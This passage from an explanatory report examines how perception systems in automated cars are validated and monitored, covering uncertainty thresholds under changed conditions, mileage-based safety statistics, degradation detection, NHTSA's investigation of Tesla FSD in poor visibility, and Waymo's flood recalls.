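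They chose each threshold on data from one condition, using a statistical method that keeps the error within the limit in that condition with 95 per cent probability. Then they applied the same threshold in another condition, switching from near to far cars, from clear weather to rain, and from one dataset and its detector to the other. They also tested each switch in reverse. They used a statistical test to classify each result as within the limit, over the limit, or inconclusive. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the recordings.

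| Result | Each frame counts as a trial | Each sequence counts as a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a clear answer | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| 1% limit shown to be exceeded | From nuScenes to KITTI in all five divisions; after some changes of distance in one or three | Never |
| 10% limit shown to be exceeded | For far cars and in rain, in at least four divisions | Never |
| 1% limit shown to hold | After some changes, with most correct detections lost | Never |

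The stated confidence does not apply when the results are counted by frame, because the frames are dependent, so the results are weaker evidence than they look that a threshold can stop working when conditions change. If sequences are counted instead, there are too few to settle almost anything. A 1 per cent error limit needs at least 299 sequences to choose a threshold. Testing it needs another 368, a larger number because the researchers used a stricter error probability for the test. The part of nuScenes they used has only 150 sequences. Each test had at most 12 rainy ones, and by the same formula even a perfect result on 12 could not show that the error was below about 26 per cent.

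#### What the threshold threw away

When the condition changed, the thresholds that still met the 1 per cent limit accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. In one case they accepted almost none, and met the limit because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no false ones. The limit was very strict for these detectors. Even thresholds chosen and tested in the same condition typically kept no more than a third of the correct detections, so the change of condition was not the main reason for the losses.

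Each time the system rejects a correct detection of a car, that car is missing from the data sent to the planner. A manufacturer that reported only the share of false detections could therefore meet its target with a system that ignores most traffic. Patel and Jung call for a second target that limits missed objects and is tested in the same conditions.

#### Why a common measure missed the change

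Researchers often rate an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. With a threshold chosen for the 10 per cent limit, the average share of false detections per frame rose from 9 per cent in clear weather to 17 per cent in rain, even though the AUROC of the confidence-based measure improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856.

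AUROC compares wrong detections with correct ones but takes no account of how many there are of each. In clear weather, 33 per cent of all detections were wrong before the threshold was applied, and in rain 42 per cent. Suppose that the threshold accepts 50 per cent of correct detections and 14 per cent of wrong ones in both kinds of weather. The share of wrong detections among those accepted is then

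Clear: 0.33 × 0.14 ÷ (0.33 × 0.14 + 0.67 × 0.50) = 12%

Rain: 0.42 × 0.14 ÷ (0.42 × 0.14 + 0.58 × 0.50) = 17%

The acceptance rates are invented, but the results match the pooled shares Patel and Jung measured. The per-frame average rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently across frames.

The study does not show that rain caused the change, because the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, and there were only 24 of them. The detectors were also below production quality. The nuScenes detector was trained for about half the usual time and found only 40 per cent of the labelled cars. The comparison between datasets changed both the detector and the surroundings, so it is weak evidence of how one car would perform in a new country. The problem with AUROC does not depend on these details, because it follows from how AUROC is defined.

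### Miles without a crash

The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles, with miles as the trials. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

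That is the minimum for a fleet with a perfect record. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the minimum is a few million miles without one. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. Ladkin (2025) notes that two pairs of researchers had made similar arguments in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier.

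A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objected to the choice of 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair for cars already on sale, but customers would then be doing the testing.

Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, and the company reports 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet would have passed the smaller number, 275 million, within days.

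Waymo's record does not complete the RAND test, which requires miles without a death. *Data* (2026), a report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

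The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. For serious injuries and deaths together, the figures are about three instead of 58. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for differences this large.

#### What the mileage shows about a rare condition

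Waymo does not publish separate figures for low sun over wet roads. If 0.2 per cent of its driving took place in those conditions, that would be about 540,000 miles. By the rule of three, even if there were no injury crashes over that distance, Waymo could only conclude that the rate was below 5.5 per million miles. The human average is 3.77, so that would not be enough to show that Waymo's cars do better than people in these conditions.

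Waymo's cars could also have a bad record in low sun on wet roads without it showing in the total. If they had injury crashes in those conditions at ten times the average human rate, there would be about 20 such crashes. They could all be among the 183, and the company could still correctly report an 82 per cent reduction.

An independent comparison shows how an average can hide a worse result in one city. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), IIHS researchers studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers overall, but 4 per cent above it in Austin. The small difference in Austin could be chance, and Waymo's newer figures for injuries there are far better than those for human drivers.

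The total also excludes freeways and covers only surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 because the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes 11 incidents in closed lanes that led to a recall of 4,488 vehicles. None caused a collision, so a crash rate would not include them.

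Finally, the miles come from many versions of the software. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list discussion, points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Koopman (2025) adds that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles from its releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics, and says that it tests each new release separately. Most updates leave much of a system's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all old miles would be too strict. But nobody can tell from the total how many miles count for the current version in a particular condition.

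### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that even a billion test miles may not help much. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary fleets. Each encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Each drives a billion test miles, and its engineers fix every kind of surprise they have seen.

| | Fleet with few kinds of surprise | Fleet with many kinds |
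|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

The second fleet encounters about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. After its engineers fix them, 99,000 kinds remain, so the cars are hardly safer. Statisticians call a distribution with so many rare events heavy-tailed. The conclusion depends on four assumptions.

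The claim that *surprises come in very many kinds, each of them rare* has to be tested by measurement, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* supports the claim by pointing out that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a portable one, but the car should respond differently. Critics can reply that the number of kinds depends on how finely engineers divide them, as it does in a Good–Turing estimate, and that a hundred thousand surprises might be variations on a few hundred weaknesses.

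*Together, rare surprises cause too much harm to accept.* Waymo replies that its crash rates would not be so far below those of human drivers if its cars could not handle many difficult situations. Those rates are good evidence about the total risk in the cities where Waymo operates, since they include harm from rare surprises. They are weaker evidence about new cities and weather, where the cars will meet different surprises.

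Expert analysis and simulation can reveal some dangers before a car meets them on the road. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this when estimating their probability. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Koopman objects that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of.

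*A fix removes only the kind of surprise that prompted it.* If each of the 1,000 fixes also removed 49 related kinds, only half of the 100,000 kinds would remain, and the distance between surprises would double to two million miles. Retraining can bring these wider benefits, but it can also make a detector worse in other conditions, as happened with Pettersen and Zhu's cone detector in snow. Koopman adds that some fixes fail even for the case they target, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

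A manufacturer therefore cannot tell from the distance driven alone which of the two fleets it has. This does not prove that road testing is useless. The better evidence is whether new kinds of failure become rarer as the miles increase.

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers a way around the problem, in which a company watches for near misses and fixes each kind before it causes harm. This works best if surprises arrive one at a time. But when a storm clears over a city just before sunset, hundreds of cars may face a low sun over wet roads within the same hour, before anyone has time to make a fix.

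Averages can also hide who bears the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen argue that a single figure for net risk is not enough, and that a safe vehicle must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet could halve total deaths while killing more pedestrians. Waymo's published figures show 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes, so they do not fit this pattern, but the total alone could not have ruled it out.

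### One test set, many releases

A score loses some of its value each time developers use the same test set. Suppose that a manufacturer has the 299 low-sun encounters it needs and requires a detector to find every vehicle. A detector that misses 1 per cent passes by luck 5 per cent of the time. If the company tests 20 versions that are all equally bad, each on a fresh set of encounters, the chance that at least one passes is

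1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If every version is tested on the same set, the chance is usually lower because similar versions tend to miss the same vehicles, but it is still above 5 per cent. The company releases the version that passed, and its perfect score looks the same as that of a detector that passed on its first attempt.

Developers can inflate the score further by studying the failures. Suppose a detector misses 20 vehicles in a set of 1,000. The team looks at those 20 images, adds similar ones to the training data, and retrains until the detector finds 15 of them. Recall on the test set rises from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent. Recall on the road rises as much only if the retraining helps equally with vehicles the team has not examined. If it taught the detector to handle a particular white van on a particular bend, recall on the road will hardly change. This can happen even if the team never trains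 on a test image.

A manufacturer can allow for repeated attempts by making each one harder to pass. Patel and Jung do this for safety arguments that rely on several results at once, dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results. For 20 releases, each test would have an error probability of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 and would need 597 encounters without a miss, only about twice the 299 needed for a single attempt. The correction works for a reused set only if the testers tell the developers nothing except whether each version passed. Once the developers have seen which vehicles a version missed, they need new encounters for an unbiased score.

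Patel and Jung also chose the threshold on one set of data and tested it on another. A manufacturer can do the same by giving a separate team a set of test recordings that the developers never see, and replacing it regularly. Replacing recordings of dry roads at noon is easy, because a day's driving supplies plenty of new vehicles. Replacing recordings of low sun over wet roads may take another winter, so a company has the most reason to reuse old recordings for the conditions in which it has the fewest cases.

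## How failures are caught or missed after release

The manufacturer's fourth premise was that the system or its driver would notice in time if something still went wrong. In the running example, neither did. The software discarded the box around the stopped vehicle, and the driver got no warning that glare had spoiled the camera's picture. Many cars can detect when their own sensing has become unreliable, a function called *degradation detection*. They can then warn the driver, slow down or switch off the affected function.

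### How degradation detection works

The simplest check counts saturated pixels and pixels that hardly change while the car is moving, which probably lie behind dirt, ice or condensation. The software raises an alarm when such pixels fill more than a set share of the image.

An alarm for saturated pixels must trigger at a very small share of the image to catch a patch just large enough to hide a vehicle. Suppose a camera takes images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and an object 1 m wide appears 24 pixels wide at 50 m. A vehicle 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high then covers about 43 × 36 = 1,550 pixels at that distance. An alarm set at 1 per cent of the image would not go off until about 20,700 pixels were saturated, which is 13 times the area of the vehicle in the image. Engineers can set a stricter limit for the lane ahead, but then a white van or a pair of headlights may set off the alarm.

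A second check measures contrast. Fog and veiling glare weaken edges in the image, so the software can raise an alarm when it finds too few of them. But an empty concrete road under cloud also has few edges. To distinguish it from fog or glare, the software needs to check for something that should be visible, such as a lane marking it detected clearly a moment earlier.

Software can also compare sensor readings. If the radar reports an object 60 m ahead and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement alone doesn't show which, because radar reports false objects too. A car with several cameras can compare their overlapping views, but a low sun may dazzle every camera that faces it.

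The most general method scores how much an image differs from the training data. Engineers describe each image by a few numbers, *x*, usually taken from inside the detector's network. From the training images they calculate the average of these numbers, *μ*, and their covariance, Σ, which records how they vary together. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

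For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance *D* is its distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images, and a new image has one 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual by itself, but *D* is 6.7 because the two almost always rose and fell together in training. *D* can therefore flag a new combination of familiar conditions.

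A novelty score measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is different from how difficult it is for the detector. A car with a kayak on its roof may score high even though the detector finds it easily. A reflection that produces the same numbers as ordinary tail lamps scores low, although it misleads the detector.

#### False alarms

Serious degradation is rare, so most warnings from even a fairly accurate monitor can be false. Suppose the camera is seriously degraded in 50 of 10,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive setting catches 90 per cent of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the others. A stricter setting catches 60 per cent and raises a false alarm in 0.2 per cent.

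| Setting | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| Strict | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |

With the sensitive setting, someone who drives an hour a day would get more than one false alarm a day and would probably learn to ignore the alarms. With the strict setting, false alarms come about once every eight days, but the car gives no warning in 40 per cent of the minutes when the camera is degraded.

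#### A blind spot in common

A monitor trained on labelled examples has the same weakness as the detector it checks. If developers trained it on fog, dirt and heavy rain, it may not react to a bright reflection beside a vehicle. Some designs make this worse by sharing the first layers of one network between the monitor and the detector to save computing time. If those layers turn glare into the same numbers as a pale road surface, neither the monitor nor the detector can tell the two apart.

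Testing the monitor on known conditions hides how many misses it will fail to flag after release. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of the perception system's misses that have a known cause and 10 per cent of the rest. In the test recordings, 950 of 1,000 misses have known causes, so the monitor flags about 908 of the 1,000. The developers then fix many of the known weaknesses. After release, only half of the misses have known causes, and the same monitor flags 525 in every 1,000.

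Some measurements suggest that monitors meant to catch perception failures can miss them. When Patel and Jung applied an uncertainty threshold from clear weather to rain, it let through more false detections. Comparing several detectors would not have revealed the missed stop sign in one drive studied by Vassilev and colleagues, because all five detectors missed it and their scores hardly differed.

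#### Time to react

An alarm also has to come early enough for the car to stop. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 m a second. If the monitor takes one second to decide and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, the car travels 97 m before the brakes act. If it then brakes at half the acceleration of gravity on a wet road, it needs another 79 m to stop. The total is 176 m, or 6.3 seconds at the original speed. In strong glare a camera may not show a stopped vehicle that far away, so a useful monitor has to react to the glare itself, before anything is in the way.

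The US braking standard, FMVSS 127, will require cars to detect malfunctions continuously, including those caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to show the driver a warning symbol. The symbol must also come on if the system adjusts its performance so far that it no longer meets the braking requirements. These rules suit ice or mud on the windscreen. It is doubtful that they cover glare from a low sun, because the sun does not obstruct the sensor and a system that has not recognised the glare will not have adjusted its performance.

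### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best public evidence on degradation detection in customers' cars comes from an American investigation of Tesla. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads while the driver supervises. The company's earlier cars used cameras and radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to drop the radar in mid-2021, developed a degradation detection system for the camera-only cars, and sent it to new and existing vehicles as a software update.

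NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, and one other crash led to a reported injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com. The agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect and respond to poor visibility, whether there had been similar crashes, and what Tesla had changed.

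NHTSA closed that phase of its FSD investigation on 18 March 2026, having identified nine crashes that had caused one death and one injury. It had learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the press and two from Tesla. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

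The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, 212 days later, and began to develop an update to its degradation detection the next day. This case shows that information about a crash can take months to reach the people who might prevent another. The report was not necessarily late, because the deadline depends on when a company learns of a crash.

Tesla estimated that, if installed, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes and would have made no difference to the other six. Even in the first three, an earlier alert might not have prevented the crash. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

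NHTSA also could not tell how many such crashes there had been. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so the count of nine may be too low. The count also doesn't give a failure rate for the monitor, because crash reports don't include the cases where a timely warning prevented a crash.

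#### The engineering analysis

On the day it closed the first phase, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. In the opening document, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated version of the system and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It cites data that "raise concerns" but has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

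In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, many with long lists of sub-questions, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests show what an outside engineer would need to know to judge a monitor. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time remains before it disengages. Tesla must also give detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two monitors, named "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it must supply the thresholds, the counts of correct and false alarms, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust.

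Several requests concern the balance between false and missed alarms. Tesla must describe changes since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and any resulting rise in missed detections. It must also explain a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A company might soften an alert because drivers see it too often without cause, but a driver looking elsewhere can easily miss a silent yellow symbol. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired.

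The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle "cannot clear". It notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some light sources. The investigation therefore concerns conditions more severe than a sunny day or a shower.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing in the autumn, and the agency had not announced an outcome by early December. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says such an analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would be September 2027, and ends either in closure or in pressure for a recall. Electrek is a persistent critic of FSD, and its headline makes a recall sound closer than NHTSA's documents do.

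#### Tesla's position

In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and for the tests behind the claim. If the term means that the network reads the sensor's raw values and skips the image processor, this could help, because processing an image to look good discards detail in very bright and very dark areas. But it would not recover detail from saturated pixels or remove the random variation that scattered sunlight adds. The physics therefore does not support the claim that it eliminates the degradation, at least for an ordinary image sensor.

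Tesla also relies on the driver. A footnote on its website says that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA's letter cites this footnote alongside other statements, including one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk said it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks Tesla whether the statement matches the system's design and test results.

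A driver who believes such a statement has less reason to watch the road when the sun is low. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Nobody has confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on, or linked the crash to poor visibility. But if the driver's account is true, neither he nor the car responded to a danger marked by cones, flares and emergency lights.

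### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Musk's main argument for using only cameras is that radar and lidar can make a car less safe, because the software must choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. This is a real problem. Suppose a camera misses 2 per cent of vehicles and detects a nonexistent one in 0.1 per cent of empty scenes, a radar does so at rates of 5 and 0.5 per cent, and all these errors are independent.

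| Rule | Vehicles missed | Needless braking in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports a vehicle | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Brake only if both report it | 6.9% | 0.0005% |

With the first of the two rules for combining sensors, the car brakes needlessly six times as often as with the camera alone. With the second, which the Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash followed, it misses more than three times as many vehicles as with the camera alone. Good fusion software weighs the evidence from each sensor and usually does better than either rule, but it takes work to get right, and using only cameras is cheaper.

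The night-time pedestrian tests by Kidd and Spivey are some of the best independent evidence for cameras. Of the three cars tested, only the Subaru had no radar, and it almost always avoided the dummy. This shows that a good camera system can clearly beat a poor combination of camera and radar, at least in the dark. The tests did not include sun glare.

Tesla's crash figures support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between airbag-deploying crashes with FSD engaged. Tesla often compares this with an American average of about 699,000 miles. Teslarati, though generally friendly to the company, considers manually driven Teslas with active safety features on a fairer baseline. They go about 2.1 million miles between such crashes, which reduces FSD's advantage from roughly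 seven times to about 2.5. Even this compares a supervised system with a driver alone, possibly on different roads, and does not show whether the same system would crash less with radar.

NHTSA also looked into the opposite error, needless braking. On 2 July 2026, the same day as its letter about visibility, it closed an evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. This counts in Tesla's favour, but a low rate of harmful false alarms does not offset failures to detect vehicles.

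The case for using several kinds of sensor is strongest in the condition from the running example, because sunlight saturates cameras but does not disturb radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls a camera-only Tesla essentially blind in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA says only that performance "degrades significantly", and it has not compared the cars with similar ones that have radar. In its letter, the agency asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence.

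Waymo's driverless cars, which combine cameras, radar and lidar, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They also differ from Teslas in their maps, their software and the limited areas they serve, so their safety record can't be attributed to the sensors alone. Neither company's overall record shows how its cars behave when driving towards the sun. For that situation, the physics and the Tesla crashes both support adding radar, provided the software can use a radar echo from a stationary vehicle.

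### When redundancy fails

Low sun over a wet road can make a camera and a lidar miss the same vehicle. Safety engineers often describe such shared causes with a *beta factor*, *β*, the share of each sensor's failures that have a cause in common. If each sensor misses a share *p* of vehicles, both miss

*β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one vehicle in 1,000, and 5 per cent of those misses have a shared cause that affects both sensors. Out of a million vehicles, both sensors would miss about 50 because of the shared cause and about 0.9 by coincidence, for a total of about 51. If the engineers had assumed that all the misses were independent, they would have expected one.

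A third sensor subject to the same shared cause reduces the total only from 51 to 50. Halving *β* instead reduces it to about 26. The manufacturer therefore gains far more from a sensor that uses a different physical principle than from another copy of one it already has.

Some shared causes of failure are not physical. Two detectors can learn from the same faulty labels, or the fusion software may discard stationary radar echoes that would have corrected the camera's error. A single planner also usually determines how the car responds to the sensors' results, and adding more sensors would not correct a mistake in the planner.

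### Waymo and the flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers was on a road in San Antonio, Texas, with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to the company's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the water washed the car off the road.

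The sensors had worked. The fault, according to the report, was that the car might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. This looks like what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification, although the report's cause field is blank.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, excluding more weather conditions and changing its maps to keep the cars off fast roads where flooding was likely. Four days later its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. Because Waymo owns the vehicles, they all had the new limits before the recall. A company that sells its cars has to reach them one by one, and in Tesla's case the regulator did not know which cars had the update. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo called the problem an "area of improvement" specific to higher-speed roads.

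These limits were an interim remedy that kept the cars away from places where a flood seemed likely but didn't change what a car did when it reached a flood. NHTSA wrote to Waymo asking it to file an amended report once it had a final remedy.

The interim remedy fell short in Atlanta on 20 May, when a downpour flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. An empty car got stuck. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes another car, carrying a journalist, that got stuck three times. This car drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and later chose the lane with deeper water while other cars got through in the next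 lane. Staff had to reverse it out twice. Waymo paused service in Atlanta and four Texas cities that month.

Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports faster alerts for changing weather and software that better detected flood water and steered around it. By October the company said it had fixed the problem.

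On 18 November a storm brought 58.7 mm of rain to central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five of its cars still got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before remote staff could move the car. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes two cars that blocked traffic. These reports don't mention any car being swept away, so the outcome was milder than in April, but the cars still did not reliably avoid floodwater.

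Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast for the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### Operating limits

A narrower operational design domain can prevent harm even from a failure that the engineers do not understand, because it keeps the car out of the conditions where the failure would occur. The suspension on 23 November worked this way, though it cost the company its revenue and left customers to find other transport. It was possible only because the forecast came in time. In Atlanta, the same kind of limit failed because it depended on a warning that had not yet gone out.

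Low sun is much easier to predict than a flash flood, because it depends only on the place, the time and the direction of the road. A taxi company could use wiper activity and recent rainfall records to judge fairly well which roads are wet, then keep its cars off those that lead towards a sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon. This would rule out some trips during the evening rush hour in winter, so the company would want evidence that the danger justified it.

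Limits on the conditions in which a system may operate only help if someone already knows which conditions are dangerous. A rule about low sun over wet roads would do nothing about reflective strips at night. Manufacturers of private cars also have a commercial reason to keep the limits wide. One post in NHTSA's letter to Tesla advertises that FSD "isn’t limited to select highways or specific conditions".

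### Staged release and fleet monitoring

A company can also give new software to a few vehicles first. Suppose a new version has a fault that causes a dangerous event once in 100,000 miles on average. If 100 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 105,000 miles in a week, and the fault has a 65 per cent chance of appearing at least once. At the same daily mileage, a fleet of 3,791 cars would have nearly six such events a day. Starting with a small fleet therefore limits the harm, but someone may still experience a dangerous event before the company finds the fault.

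A staged release works best for catching common faults that appear in the season and city of the trial. A fault that occurs once in ten million miles has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a week of trials covering 100,000 miles, and a fault that needs a low winter sun will not appear in a June trial. After the flood recall, Waymo's cars drove in San Antonio for a few weeks without customers, then took riders from a waiting list, and in mid-October the service opened to everyone, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). This gave the new software time on the road, but it could test the response to floods only if it rained hard.

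Once a system is in general use, the manufacturer can look for failures in the data its cars send back. A missed vehicle is hard to find this way because the car records no error when it happens. The best clues come from what happens a moment later. If the detector first reports a vehicle at 20 m that must have been there at 60 m, software can go back through the recording and mark the earlier frames as misses. Hard braking by the driver while the assistance system carries on is another sign. Both can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt, since most late detections end without a crash. But the company has to save the recordings and label the conditions in them, and Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels kept it from uniformly identifying even the crashes.

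Monitoring also shows whether a remedy has worked. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA reopened the question in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

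In July 2026 Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A remedy that removes only one of these causes can leave the fault in place. California's freeway ban and a further recall for closed lanes followed in November.

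### Reporting duties

Regulators learn of most failures from the companies. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or an automated system was in use shortly before impact. The agency learned of most of the crashes in the Tesla investigation through these reports. Companies do not have to report a near miss, such as when a car fails to detect a stopped vehicle and the driver swerves to avoid it.

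Recall law goes further, because a company must report a safety defect once it has identified one, even if nobody has been hurt. The flood recall, for example, followed an incident in which the car was empty. But the duty starts only when the company decides it has a defect, so it depends on good monitoring and on the company's willingness to call a problem a defect. Texas introduced its own rules in 2026. The requirements Texas Public Radio lists are registration with the state, emergency plans with local police and a public engagement portal, none of which would measure how well a car detects what is around it.

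The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. The United Nations regulations of June 2026 also make monitoring after release part of the approval, and inspectors can examine both how a manufacturer manages safety and what has happened on the road. Such monitoring could reveal a weakness before it causes a crash, if companies record near misses and regulators ask for them. The UN regulations are not yet binding, and they are for self-driving vehicles, so they would not cover a Level 2 system like FSD. The United States does not use this approval system.

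None of these duties requires a company to publish how often its detector misses vehicles when the sun is low. NHTSA has now asked Tesla for detection distances in glare, but nearly five years after the company began removing the radar and two and a half years after the fatal crash.
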